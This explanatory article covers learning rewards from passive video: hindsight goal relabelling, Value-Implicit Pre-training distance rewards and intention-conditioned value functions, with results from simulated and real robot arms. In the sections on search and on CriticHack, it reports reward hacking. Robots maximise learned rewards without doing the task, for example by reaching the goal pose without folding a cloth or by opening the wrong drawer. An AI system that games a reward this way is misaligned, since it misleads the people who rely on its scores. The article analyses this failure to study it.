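# Learning rewards from unlabelled video through latent intentions

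## What a recording leaves out, and what an intention can replace

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying to maximize a numerical score, the reward. An engineer normally writes the rule that assigns the reward, and the program learns from its own attempts, each of which leaves a log of its actions and rewards. Videos of people cooking, recorded games and laboratory footage of robots are a much larger source of experience, but hardly any of them come with a score or the commands that produced the motion. Researchers can still extract something that works like a reward from such recordings. Many of their methods model what an agent would reach if it were pursuing a particular goal, which is represented by a variable called the latent intention.

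A short clip can illustrate the basic ideas. A person walks up to a kitchen unit, takes hold of the handle of a closed drawer and pulls the drawer open.

### The vocabulary, on one drawer

A state is the situation at one moment, including where the hand is and how far the drawer is open. A camera captures only an image, which methods in this field mostly use as the state. This is a simplification, because a single frame doesn't show how fast the hand is moving or what is behind a cupboard door. An action is what the agent does next, which for a robot arm is a motor command lasting a fraction of a second. A policy, written π, is a rule that picks an action for each state.

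The reward r is a number for each step, say 1 when the drawer stands open and 0 before that. What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses γ = 0.99 in a worked example. A reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so a policy that opens the drawer sooner earns a higher return. The factor also sets how far ahead the agent looks, roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. At ten steps per second, γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of about two seconds, which is long enough to pull a drawer open but not to cross the kitchen first.

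The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. A frame with the hand on the handle and a frame with the person still in the doorway both earn a reward of 0, but the first has a higher value because the person is closer to opening the drawer. Value functions are important for learning from video because they can distinguish between frames before the task succeeds, when the reward is still 0. The related function Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, so an agent that has it can choose an action by comparing the Q-values.

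How does a program estimate such values? It could wait until each attempt ends, add up the rewards and average over many attempts. Temporal-difference learning is quicker. After a single step from state s to the next state s′, it moves the estimate for s a little towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for s′:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Here η is the size of the correction. Suppose the clip has four states (hand away, hand on handle, drawer half out, drawer open), that only the last gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and that γ = 0.9 and η = 1. All estimates start at 0. The first pass through the clip in order sets the value of the open drawer to 1. Each of the next three passes carries value one state further back from the goal, giving 0.9 to the half-open drawer, then 0.81 to the hand on the handle, and then 0.729 to the hand away from it.

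Because each update needs only two neighbouring states, the method can join pieces of different recordings. For example, it can join a clip of a hand reaching a handle to another that begins with the hand already there. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a set of test tasks for agents that must reach goals, calls this goal stitching and points out that it helps even when every recording comes from an expert. However, the program trains its estimates towards other estimates, and *Reinforcement Learning* warns that with neural networks this can make the values diverge.

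A program that learns online collects new data by acting as it learns, while one that learns offline has only a fixed dataset. Video is an extreme kind of offline data, since nobody can rerun a clip to see what would have happened if someone had pulled harder. Several systems that learn from video begin offline and then practise online.

### What the camera does not record

*Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions* (Ghosh, Bhateja and Levine, 2023) calls sequences of observations without action labels or rewards passive data. The drawer clip is an example. The methods make up for the missing information in different ways, and they don't replace all of it.

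The clip shows a hand moving but doesn't record the commands that would make a robot arm move the same way. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* that images cannot fully determine the forces and contacts involved. A stiff drawer and a smooth one, for example, may look much the same. Even a complete log of the person's muscle activity would not supply the robot's commands, because a gripper is shaped differently from a hand and a robot's camera isn't positioned where a person's eyes are. These differences in body, viewpoint and actions between the filmed agent and the agent in training are called the embodiment gap. The missing actions are a severe loss for value learning, because Q(s, a) is used to compare actions and the clip records none.

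Rewards are missing too. The update rule above contains a term r, and the clip supplies no number to put there.

The clip also doesn't state the goal. The person may have wanted a spoon, or may have been checking whether the runner sticks. Ordinarily, a missing goal is the same gap as missing rewards, since a reward function states the goal. The two gaps differ once a program starts to make up its own rewards, because it can then have plenty of rewards and still no information about what anyone wants.

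Ego4D is the best-known large store of such footage, and several of these systems train on it. In *Ego4D*, Grauman, Westbury and colleagues (2021) assembled 3,670 hours of first-person video from 931 people in 74 locations across 9 countries. Participants wore a head-mounted camera for one to ten hours at a time, and most of the footage shows unscripted cooking, cleaning, crafts, errands and work. They gave informed consent and could review and redact their own video. The researchers acknowledge gaps in the collection: most participants lived in cities or college towns, the pandemic led to a lot of footage of people at home, and limited battery life meant participants recorded more of the active parts of their day.

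Ego4D comes with text descriptions of what the camera wearer was doing, written by annotators who watched all of the video. They wrote about 13 sentences per minute of video, or 3.85 million in total. A method that trains on the frames alone discards this text and treats the dataset as unlabelled. Whether a method counts as learning from passive data therefore depends on which parts of the dataset it uses.

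### Rewards that nobody has to score

The method for supplying the missing rewards predates its use on video. After any attempt, the program picks a state that the attempt reached, treats it as if it had been the goal from the start, and recomputes the rewards. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a hockey player who misses the net to the right. The shot would have gone in if the net had been further to the right, so a learner can store it as a successful shot at a net in that position.

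The simplest experiment in "Hindsight Experience Replay" shows how much relabelling goals can matter. The state is a string of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent receives −1 at every step until the string matches a target. A standard value-learning algorithm solved the task only up to n = 13. For longer strings it practically never hit the target, so it never saw a reward other than −1. The same algorithm with relabelled goals solved the task up to n = 50. That agent practised online and logged its own actions, which video doesn't provide, but the relabelling carries over to video because recomputing the reward takes only the states and the chosen goal.

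Any frame of the drawer clip can serve as a goal for the frames before it. A clip of 200 frames contains 19,900 pairs of an earlier and a later frame, and each pair can yield training examples without human scoring. Ghosh and colleagues set the reward to 1 when the current state is the goal and 0 otherwise. *ViVa* (Dashora, Ghosh and Levine, 2025), a system that trains on Ego4D, subtracts 1 from this, so the reward is 0 at the goal and −1 everywhere else.

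The difference is one of reading more than of substance. Take a state from which the goal is k steps away, and let the episode end there. The first convention gives it the value

V = γᵏ

and the second gives it

V = −(1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹) = −(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, a frame 15 steps before the open drawer has a value of 0.86 under the first convention and about −14.0 under the second. At 17 steps, the values are 0.84 and −15.7. Both conventions rank the frames in the same order. The second value is minus the discounted number of steps remaining, which makes it convenient as a penalty for being far from the goal.

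Almost no two camera frames match pixel for pixel, so the test for whether a state is the goal succeeds only when the program has sampled the current frame itself as the goal. The reward is therefore extremely rare, and the program must rely almost entirely on temporal-difference learning to spread it to other frames.

The other detail is what counts as the goal. A whole frame includes the drawer, but also the light from the window and the mug on the worktop. Park and colleagues use complete states as goals because this requires no knowledge of the domain. In their robot experiments, Andrychowicz and colleagues instead defined the goal as the object's position, within a small tolerance, and ignored the rest. That goal is more useful for most purposes, but someone had to decide that the object's position mattered and have a way to measure it. Raw video doesn't include that decision or the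 measurements.

### An intention where the action was

Goal rewards supply the missing r but not the missing actions, which ordinary value learning needs to work out what the *best* behaviour would achieve, rather than what the filmed person did. Ghosh and colleagues replace the action a with an intention z. Their value function predicts the chance of reaching some future state, which they call an outcome, if the agent acts on z, whereas a conventional one predicts future reward if the agent takes a.

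The substitution works because two neighbouring frames contain some evidence about intentions. When the hand in the clip moves towards the handle, it gets closer to opening the drawer, so the step fits someone who wanted the drawer open. It is a poor step for someone who wanted to reach the fridge. A program with rough value estimates for both goals can make this comparison, then use the step mainly to update its value estimates for the intention that the step fits. The calculation doesn't use any commands to a hand or motor.

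The literature uses "intention" in several senses, and much confusion comes from conflating them. Ghosh and colleagues formally define an intention z as an index of a reward function r_z, and acting on z means acting optimally under r_z. This definition implies nothing about anyone's mind, and it is broad enough to cover having a drawer open, keeping it shut, or never going near it.

In the experiments, "intention" has the narrower meaning of a goal that the learner picks. The learner draws a frame from the dataset and takes reaching that frame as its objective, even though the person in the clip may never have cared about it. If it draws the frame in which the drawer is a third of the way out, then "get the drawer a third of the way out" is the intention for that training step. The learner assigns these intentions rather than discovering what the people on film intended.

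Zheng, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models*, do mean a hidden cause of behaviour. Their starting point is that large datasets come from many people doing different things, and that nobody wrote down who was doing what. They treat the intention as an unobserved variable and train a network to infer it from the recorded behaviour. To make this possible they assume that two consecutive steps share the same intention. That is plausible while the hand pulls the drawer and false at the instant when the person has the spoon and turns to the stove. Their data also include the actions, so only the rewards are missing and the setting is easier than that of passive data proper. And what the network infers is a vector of numbers. It may separate drawer-openers from table-wipers, but it comes with no description of either. (Inverse reinforcement learning goes a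 step further and tries to recover the reward function that would explain the behaviour.)

A latent intention represents what the agent was trying to achieve, perhaps over minutes, while a latent action represents what it did between two frames. *DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses latent actions on a large scale to train a model that predicts how a scene will look after a robot acts. One network receives two consecutive frames and compresses the change between them into a short vector. A second network receives the earlier frame and that vector, and must reconstruct the later frame. Since the vector is too small to hold the whole picture, it ends up holding mainly the motion. The team used these vectors in place of action labels on about 44,700 hours of human video, then trained the model on robot data with real actions so that it could respond to actual commands. This method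 fills in the missing actions but not the other information a recording leaves out. For example, a latent action for pulling a drawer handle describes the pull but doesn't indicate whether an open drawer is desirable. *Learning Skills from Action-Free Videos* (Fang, Hung and colleagues, 2025) notes that latent-action models typically cover a single step, and lists them separately from reward models that infer how far a task has progressed.

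### Which goal is wanted

Even if training worked perfectly, the program would only have accurate values for every goal in the footage. It could calculate equally well how far any frame is from an open drawer, a closed drawer, or a drawer left ajar with a hand hovering over it, but nothing in the procedure marks any of these goals as the one to pursue. The rewards could be generated automatically because every frame was treated as an equally good goal, so they don't rank the goals.

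A person must therefore supply a task signal, in some form, to specify which goal is wanted. *OGBench* separates this choice of goal from the learning, which involves no human judgement. Park and colleagues ask the agent to learn, from data without rewards, how to reach any state from any other in as few steps as possible. They chose five pairs of a start and a goal for each test task in advance, and the agent receives the goal at the beginning of each attempt.

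Other systems specify the task in different ways. Ghosh and colleagues first train on passive data, then on a smaller dataset that includes actions and a reward for the task. Zheng and colleagues also train without rewards first, then use data with reward labels. In robotics, Wang and colleagues describe a policy that takes the task as an additional input, either an instruction in words or a goal image showing the desired end state. People can also specify a task by comparing clips of behaviour and saying which they prefer.

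These signals differ a good deal in how much work they take to produce and how much they specify. A goal image takes little work, since someone only has to open the drawer once and photograph it. But the photograph also specifies the mug and the daylight, and the program has no way to identify these as irrelevant. A reward for success doesn't have to depend on the mug, but someone has to build a detector for open drawers.

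The 3,670 hours of daily life on film contain a great deal of evidence about what people want, since people do not open drawers at random. But this evidence is about what the camera wearers wanted at the time, and the person who later instructs the robot may want the drawer shut. A learner that samples its goals from the frames makes no use of this evidence, except that it cannot sample frames nobody ever produced. A method that infers hidden intentions uses more of it and can sort the footage by apparent purpose, but someone still has to choose among the purposes it finds.

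## Value-Implicit Pre-training: distance to a goal image as a reward

A photograph of an open drawer is an easy way to tell a robot what someone wants. To learn from it, the robot needs a number that rises as the drawer opens, computed from the photograph and the current camera image. In *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) trained a network to supply that number using only Ego4D footage, with no robot data. Earlier rewards learned from human video had needed film of people doing the particular task, paired with film of a robot doing it. Ma and colleagues trained their network once, froze it, and used it for every task that came with a goal image. They called the method Value-Implicit Pre-training (VIP).

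### Getting rid of the actions

The derivation starts by treating the people on film as the agents. A person in a clip has a goal g, which VIP takes to be the last frame of the clip, and moves towards it using human actions. Finding the best way for such a person to reach g, from recordings alone, is a problem in offline reinforcement learning:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(oₜ, g) ] − KL( d^π ‖ d^D )

Here o is a video frame, and the reward r is 0 at the goal and −1 everywhere else, as in ViVa. The second term compares how often the policy visits each combination of frame and action (d^π) with how often that combination appears in the recordings (d^D). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the two distributions differ more, so the term penalises behaviour unlike that in the recordings. The problem can't be solved in this form because the clips contain no actions, so Ma and colleagues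 use a placeholder for them.

The way out is a standard move in optimisation. A problem with constraints has a twin, called its dual, with one variable for each constraint. The constraints here are a kind of bookkeeping: a policy can't leave a frame more often than it arrives there or starts there. The variable attached to each of them plays the role of the value V(o, g), and the dual problem is to find the V that minimises

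(1 − γ) E[ V(o₀, g) ] + log E[ exp( r(o, g) + γV(o′, g) − V(o, g) ) ]

where o₀ is the first frame of a clip and o and o′ are neighbouring frames. The expression inside exp is the temporal-difference error, the quantity that each temporal-difference update tries to shrink. No action appears anywhere. In this problem an action matters only through the frame it leads to, and the clip already contains that frame. The step does assume that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A camera image that doesn't show whether the drawer is locked violates the assumption, since the same pull then has two possible outcomes.

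A separate network would normally represent V. VIP has none. Its only network is an image encoder φ, which turns a picture into a list of 1,024 numbers, its embedding, and the value is minus the distance between two embeddings:

V(o, g) = −d(o, g), where d(o, g) = ‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖

If training succeeds, d(o, g) equals the discounted number of steps from o to g. Ma and colleagues used γ = 0.98, so the distance should be 9.1 for a frame ten steps before the goal and 43.4 for a frame a hundred steps before it. No distance should exceed 50.

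To get a loss for the encoder, they assume that the best V is already in hand, turn the remaining search over encoders into a minimisation, and replace one term with an upper bound that is more stable numerically. The result is

L(φ) = (1 − γ) E[ d(o₀, g) ] + log E[ exp( 1 + γd(o′, g) − d(o, g) ) ]

(The equation in the paper's main text has both distances in the exponent with the opposite signs. The paper's own pseudocode gives the form above, and so do Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *LIV*, a follow-up by the same lead author.)

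The first term pulls the first and last frames of a clip together. On its own, it could be minimized by giving every picture the same embedding, which makes all distances zero. The second term prevents this because it is large whenever d(o, g) is smaller than 1 + γd(o′, g), that is, when the earlier frame isn't far enough from the goal compared with the later one. An encoder that maps everything to one point has a loss of exactly 1, while one that spaces out a 50-step clip correctly has a loss of 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.64.

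Because of the exponential, the second term penalises underestimating the remaining distance much more than overestimating it by the same amount. Suppose similar frames lead quickly to an open drawer in one clip and only after a long pause in another. The learned distance will be biased towards the slow clip. (In the dual problem, before the substitution, the exponential has the opposite bias.) This is a problem for footage of ordinary life. In *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, Verghese and Atkeson (2026) object to all rewards based on time to the goal for a related reason: whenever the person on film hesitates or turns to something else, every earlier frame gets a worse value than it should.

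### How it differs from R3M

Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022) trained the image encoder *R3M* on Ego4D a few months before VIP. Like VIP, R3M uses the order of frames. Its training takes three frames from a clip and makes the embedding of the first more similar to the second than to the third, or to a frame from another video. It also uses the clips' written descriptions and a penalty that keeps the embeddings sparse. Training on frame order in this way teaches the encoder which frames are near each other in time but, unlike VIP's second term, doesn't set a fixed amount by which the distance should shrink at each step.

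Ma and colleagues used the same 72,000 short clips (4.3 million frames), network architecture and training settings as R3M, but left out the text. The comparison is therefore a fairly clean test of the training objective. It is less fair to R3M, though, because Nair and colleagues built it as a frozen vision module for robots that imitate demonstrations and did not propose using distances between its embeddings as a reward.

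### The reward and its bumps

For a robot with a goal image g, the reward for moving from one frame to the next is the fall in distance:

R(oₜ, oₜ₊₁; g) = d(oₜ, g) − d(oₜ₊₁, g)

If four frames of a robot opening a drawer are at distances 5.0, 4.2, 4.5 and 2.0 from the goal image, the rewards for the three steps between them are 0.8, −0.3 and 2.5. The intermediate distances cancel, so the rewards add up to 3.0, the total fall from 5.0 to 2.0. A planner that picks the action sequence with the largest total reward therefore picks the one whose last frame looks nearest to the goal image.

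Ma and colleagues call the −0.3 a bump. A planner that looks one step ahead from the second frame stays where it is, because staying earns 0 and continuing earns −0.3, so it never collects the 2.5. A planner that looks two steps ahead finds a total of 2.2 and continues. Whether a bump traps an optimiser depends on how wide the bump is and how far ahead the optimiser searches. Some bumps are faults in the embedding, but others reflect a necessary move away from the goal, as when a gripper that has come in at the wrong angle has to back away from the handle before it can take hold. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues, 2026), a proposal that doesn't yet include results for its reward, starts with a score only at the end of each attempt, because similarity to the final state usually doesn't rise steadily even along a valid path.

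On recordings of a real robot, the distance to the last frame rose on 24% of steps with VIP, compared with 32% with R3M and 44% with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Ma and colleagues prove that the distance would fall at every step of the best route if embedding distances matched the true values exactly. Real demonstrations don't follow the best route exactly, so the 24% includes both the encoder's errors and the demonstrators' detours.

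A distance also has to be symmetric, but many tasks aren't. Refilling a cup, for example, takes more steps than knocking it over. Ma and colleagues list this as a limitation but saw no harm from it in their tests. Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, later compared symmetric measures with ones that can differ by direction, using small simulated mazes and values trained with a different loss. Allowing the measure to differ by direction raised planning success from 0.63 to 0.71 and from 0.94 to 0.96 in two versions of a room divided by a wall, and from 0.49 to 0.63 in a maze. Success rose even where the true value was symmetric, so the extra flexibility may have helped more than the asymmetry. They also point out that discounted values are nearly flat far from the goal. With VIP's discount factor, one step forward should reduce the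 distance by 0.83 from ten steps away but by only 0.14 from a hundred steps away, a change that a small error in the embedding can hide.

### Twelve tasks in a simulated kitchen

The main test used FrankaKitchen, a simulated kitchen in which a robot arm does tasks such as opening cupboards and turning knobs. Ma and colleagues ran 12 tasks from 3 camera positions with 3 random seeds, for 108 runs per encoder. Each task had one goal image. The arm started near the object it had to manipulate in the easy setting, and always above the edge of the stove in the hard setting.

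The first experiment involved no learning by the robot. At each step a planner proposed 32 sequences of 12 actions, tried them out in the simulator, and scored them by the embedding reward. This gave the planner a perfect forecast of every action's result, which no real robot has, but it also meant that failures came from the reward or the search. VIP solved about 30% of the tasks and was the only encoder to make real progress in the hard setting.

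VIP had a large lead only when the embeddings also had to supply the reward, so its advantage apparently did not come from better visual features alone. When Ma and colleagues used the encoders only as vision modules for imitation, across a wider set of tasks, R3M reached 55.9% success and VIP 53.6%. Training on values helped, but the choice of objective mattered. A simpler version, which minimised the squared temporal-difference error and left out the term joining first and last frames, beat all the earlier encoders in the easy setting but did far worse than VIP in the hard one.

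In a second experiment, the robot practised online for 500,000 steps in the easy setting and a million in the hard one. When VIP supplied both the reward and the description of the scene, the robot succeeded about 40% of the time overall. With VIP's description but a reward only for finishing the task, it solved nothing. It still failed under that reward when given the exact positions of the objects. These results are strong evidence for step-by-step rewards in this kitchen, where an arm moving at random almost never finishes a task.

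### When more search makes a robot worse

Ma and colleagues also gave the planner more sequences to choose from at each step. VIP's success rate rose to 44%, while rival encoders often did worse.

That second result is an example of reward hacking, in which an optimiser raises the reward without doing the task. More search can only help a planner find plans that score better under its reward, so if the robot then fails more often, the better-scoring plans must be worse at the task. The positions of the arm and the objects also support this explanation. With several of the rival encoders, the arm ended up further from its pose in the goal image, on average, than it was at the start. One rival, an encoder trained on Ego4D to fill in missing parts of pictures, did improve with more search, as VIP did, but it stayed far behind VIP.

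A low success rate alone would not have shown how the reward failed. The failure analysis in *SOLE-R1* (2026), a reward model that reasons about video, separates reward hacking, where the model scores a failed attempt as a success, from cases where the reward is too flat or noisy to learn from. When general-purpose vision-language models such as GPT-5 supplied the reward, the failures were mostly reward hacking. A flat reward is also a poor explanation for success falling under heavier search, because it would leave the planner's success rate roughly unchanged.

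VIP is not necessarily immune. Its reward agreed closely with a carefully engineered one from at least one camera position on 8 of the 12 kitchen tasks, but from none on the other four. When Verghese and Atkeson later used VIP's reward to train a real robot arm, success fell below that of the starting policy on all three of their tasks. In one run, the robot had to fold a cloth by carrying one corner to the opposite one, and the goal state had the gripper above the two stacked corners. The robot learned to move its gripper straight to the far corner without the cloth and stop. The arm's position was most of what distinguished the goal image, and the robot could reach that position without folding the cloth.

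Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *CriticHack* that a rising success rate can hide the same problem. They told a robot to open the middle drawer and trained it on scores from Robometer, a recent model that judges robot videos against a written instruction. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which the robot opened a different drawer and left the middle one shut rose by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of task completion instead raised success by 13.9 points, with little change in wrong-drawer failures. On a physical arm, training with Robometer increased both success and wrong-drawer failures, which rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2%.

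The same explanation applies to embedding distances. Most failures of an untrained robot are feeble, and any decent reward scores them low. Opening the wrong drawer looks like progress and scores much higher. Training shifts the robot towards behaviour that scores higher than what it did before, so it replaces feeble failures with both successes and wrong-drawer failures. Checking the reward model's accuracy beforehand doesn't help much. Robometer scored 0.85 at separating successes from failures in general, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but only 0.54 at separating successes from wrong-drawer failures. So the rise from 30% to 44% is good evidence that VIP's reward tracks the tasks better than competing rewards do, but it is little evidence of what the robot was doing in the other 56% of runs.

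### Four tasks on a real arm

Planning by trial in a simulator isn't possible on a table in a laboratory, so Ma and colleagues tested VIP differently there. They recorded demonstrations for four tasks and used the reward to decide which recorded moves the robot should copy most closely. The method, reward-weighted regression, trains a policy π to maximise

E[ exp(τR) · log π(a | φ(o)) ]

where a is the recorded action and τ sets how much the reward counts. With τ = 0 every move counts equally, and the method becomes plain imitation. With τ = 1, the three moves in the drawer example above get weights of 2.2, 0.7 and 12.2, so the policy learns mostly from the move that opened the drawer. With τ = 0.1, which the team used for every task except closing a drawer, the weights are a much gentler 1.08, 0.97 and 1.28.

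Success rates in per cent, over ten trials each, were as follows:

| Task | VIP, reward-weighted | VIP, plain imitation | R3M, reward-weighted | R3M, plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 100 | 50 | 80 | 10 |
| Push a bottle | 90 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Put a toy melon on a plate | 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fold a towel | 90 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The two VIP columns use the same encoder and recordings, so the difference between them comes from the reward. With only ten trials per task, the bottle result of 9 successes against 5 could be luck, but luck doesn't plausibly explain the total of 34 out of 40 against 13 out of 40 across all four tasks. Three of the tasks had 20 good demonstrations each, but for the drawer the team mixed 10 good demonstrations with 20 failed attempts to make learning harder. Plain imitation copies the failures too, so the drawer row partly measures how well the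 reward filters out bad data.

Pre-training on human video was essential in the robot experiments. When Ma and colleagues trained VIP from scratch on the robot recordings alone, the robot succeeded in none of its trials, and the safety system stopped most of them early.

### What people still had to supply

Ma and colleagues write that with VIP the user has to provide only a goal image. That is accurate in the kitchen, but each goal image was the last frame of a demonstration filmed from the same camera, so the task had already been done once in that kitchen. The real arm required more work. People recorded the demonstrations, including the robot's actions, and judged each trial by eye. The goal was the average embedding of the demonstrations' last frames. Averaging should dilute details that vary, such as where a mug stands, but not those that stay the same. The arm tends to finish each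 demonstration in the same place, and the cloth-folding robot exploited this shortcut.

Later systems that measure distance in an embedding have changed what a person supplies more than they have reduced it. *LIV* replaces the goal image with a sentence by training a text encoder that maps sentences into the same embedding space as the images. This requires written descriptions of the training videos, so the data is no longer passive. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a robot arm plans by predicting the embedding of future frames and choosing actions that bring it close to the embedding of a goal image. A single goal image was enough to bring the gripper within 4 cm of a target position. The robot needed two more images to pick up an object and put it somewhere else, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, with a fixed number of steps allotted to each. Training the predictor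 also required about 62 hours of robot recordings that included the arm's movements.

*SRPO* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses distance only to score failed attempts. The robot makes a batch of attempts, and the environment signals which ones succeeded. Each failed attempt then earns a partial reward based on how close it is to a successful one in V-JEPA 2's embedding space. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the success rate rose from 48.9% to 99.2%. A success always earns the full reward of 1 and a failure always earns less, so an attempt that merely resembles success can't outscore a real one. This protects against the cloth-folder's trick, but it requires a success signal, which a goal image alone doesn't provide.

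All these systems describe a task by how it should end. VIP builds this into its value function, V(o, g), which can only represent the intention to reach the frame g. The formal definition by Ghosh and colleagues is much broader because it allows any reward function. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a single image can't express tasks with required intermediate steps. VIP also doesn't predict what happens on the way to the goal. It can estimate how many steps remain until the drawer is open, but not whether someone trying to open it would knock the mug off the worktop first.

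## The intention-conditioned value function and how it is trained

To estimate the risk that someone opening a drawer knocks over a mug, a program needs the current frame, the frame the person is trying to reach, and a frame of the accident. VIP's value function takes only the first two, and Ghosh and colleagues add the third. Their intention-conditioned value function (ICVF) is

V(s, s₊, z) = E[ Σ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s₊) ]

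for an agent that starts in state s and acts on intention z. The term 1(sₜ = s₊) equals 1 if the agent is in state s₊ at step t and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts visits to the outcome s₊ and discounts the later ones. The expectation assumes that the agent acts optimally for r_z, the reward function that z stands for. For the mug, s is the current frame, z is the open drawer and s₊ is a frame with the mug on the floor. Setting s₊ equal to the goal itself gives a measure of how close the agent is to what it wants, which is the job VIP's function does.

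Ghosh and colleagues call this number a likelihood, but it isn't a probability, because it counts every step the agent spends at the outcome and can exceed 1. If the agent arrives after one step and stays, then with γ = 0.9 the value is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. Multiplying by 1 − γ gives 0.9, which is the probability of finding the agent at the outcome if the process has a 10% chance of ending at each step, including the first. If the agent is certain to pass through a state exactly once, one step from now, the value is only 0.9 and the probability is 0.09. The function measures how much of the discounted future the agent spends at an outcome, so a mug that falls and stays on the floor counts for much more than a hand that brushes the handle.

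### Every reward from one table

Take a world with three states. From S the agent can move to L or to R, and it stays wherever it arrives. For an agent that wants L, the values with γ = 0.9 are:

| Start | Outcome S | Outcome L | Outcome R |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| L | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 10 |

An agent that starts at S is there once and then at L forever. Every row adds up to 10, or 1/(1 − γ), because the agent is always somewhere. Peter Dayan introduced this kind of table in 1993, for a single policy, under the name successor representation. If the matrix P_z holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when acting on z, the whole table is

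M_z = I + γP_z + γ²P_z² + … = (I − γP_z)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The ICVF is a collection of such tables, one for each intention. In the table for an agent that wants R, the row for S reads 1, 0, 9.

No reward has entered the calculation so far, apart from the ones that define the intentions. Once someone does choose a reward r for each state, its value follows by adding up the visits:

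V_r^z(s) = Σ r(s₊) V(s, s₊, z), summed over all outcomes s₊

Suppose the reward is 2 for each step at L and −1 for each step at R. From S, acting to reach L is then worth 2 × 9 = 18 and acting to reach R is worth −1 × 9 = −9, with no new training. The risk to the mug can be calculated with the same kind of sum. No single frame covers all the ways a mug can land, so the reward would be −1 for every frame that shows it on the floor.

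The sum gives the return under r of an agent pursuing z. It equals the best possible return under r only when pursuing z is the best way to collect r.

### Splitting the function into three parts

Nobody can write out this table for camera images, because there are far too many possible frames. Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with three neural networks:

V(s, s₊, z) ≈ φ(s)ᵀ T(z) ψ(s₊)

Here φ turns the current frame into a list of d numbers, ψ does the same for the outcome frame, and T turns the intention into a d × d matrix. The formula has the same form as one that is exact for small worlds. If we write S as the vector (1, 0, 0), L as (0, 1, 0) and R as (0, 0, 1), then multiplying the table above by the vector for S on the left and the vector for L on the right picks out the entry 9. The learned version replaces these vectors with φ(s) and ψ(s₊), and the table M_z with T(z).

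With images, d must be far smaller than the number of frames, so φ has to give similar vectors to frames with similar futures. If d is too small, φ loses information that matters. In tests on two simulated mazes, raising d from 4 to 32 to 256 increased the later score from 0.48 to 0.64 to 0.66 in the medium maze, and from 0.02 to 0.20 to 0.32 in the large one. Raising d further to 2,048 made no clear difference.

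Ghosh and colleagues split the function this way to isolate φ. After training on video, they keep φ and use it to initialise the value network of an ordinary reinforcement learner, which then trains on data with actions and rewards. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) similarly use the ICVF in imitation learning, to provide the space in which they compare an imitator's states with an expert's.

Proposition 1 of the ICVF paper explains why φ should be useful for tasks that nobody had in mind during training. Let Z be the set of intentions that the model covers. Suppose that, for every z in Z, the squared errors of the approximation add up to at most ε over all pairs of a state and an outcome. Then for every reward r and every z in Z there is a vector θ such that

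Σₛ ( V_r^z(s) − φ(s)ᵀθ )² ≤ ε Σ r(s₊)²

If ε is small, a later learner can express the value of any reward as a weighted sum of the d numbers in φ(s), which is among the easiest forms to learn. The proof takes θ = T(z) Σ r(s₊)ψ(s₊). The error in V_r^z(s) is then the sum of each outcome's error multiplied by its reward, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the bound.

The proposition covers every reward, but only the intentions in Z, and in the experiments Z contains only goals of reaching a particular frame. If the reward is for moving a spoon to stir a pot, for example, the proposition guarantees that φ can express how much stirring takes place while an agent heads for a given frame. But an agent with a frame as its goal tries to get there and stay there, so it stops stirring. The best way to stir belongs to an intention outside Z, so the proposition doesn't cover its value. Ghosh and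 colleagues write in their introduction that perfectly trained features can represent optimal values for any reward function, but this holds only if Z also includes the optimal behaviour for that reward.

The bound also gets looser as the reward covers more states. A reward of 1 in a single frame leaves ε unchanged, while a reward of 1 in each of ten thousand frames multiplies it by ten thousand. Although a good θ exists, a learner with a few hundred examples may not find it.

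### A reward function as a point in space

The vector Σ r(s₊)ψ(s₊) from the proof, which Ghosh and colleagues write as ψ(r), represents every reward function in the same d-dimensional space as the outcomes. If r is 1 at one goal frame and 0 elsewhere, the sum has a single term, and ψ(r) is the embedding of that frame, the list of numbers that ψ produces for it. In practice, the latent intention z is this embedding. The reward function that is 2 at L and −1 at R maps to 2ψ(L) − ψ(R).

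In principle, a person could specify a task by scoring a sample of frames. The program would compute z = ψ(r) from the scores and use φ(s)ᵀT(z)ψ(r) as its estimate of the optimal value, without further training. The weak point is T, a neural network trained only on embeddings of single frames. A mixture such as 2ψ(L) − ψ(R) may be unlike any of them, and Proposition 1 gives no guarantee for such inputs. Touati and Ollivier studied such spaces of intentions in 2021, using data with actions, and called them forward-backward representations.

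### The training loop

Ghosh and colleagues first derive their training rule as if the recordings included actions. The true ICVF satisfies

V(s, s₊, z) = 1(s = s₊) + γ E[ V(s′, s₊, z) ]

where s′ is the next state after the action that is best for z. That action maximises r_z(s) + γE[V(s′, z, z)]. The intention alone determines what the agent does, and the outcome only determines which visits count.

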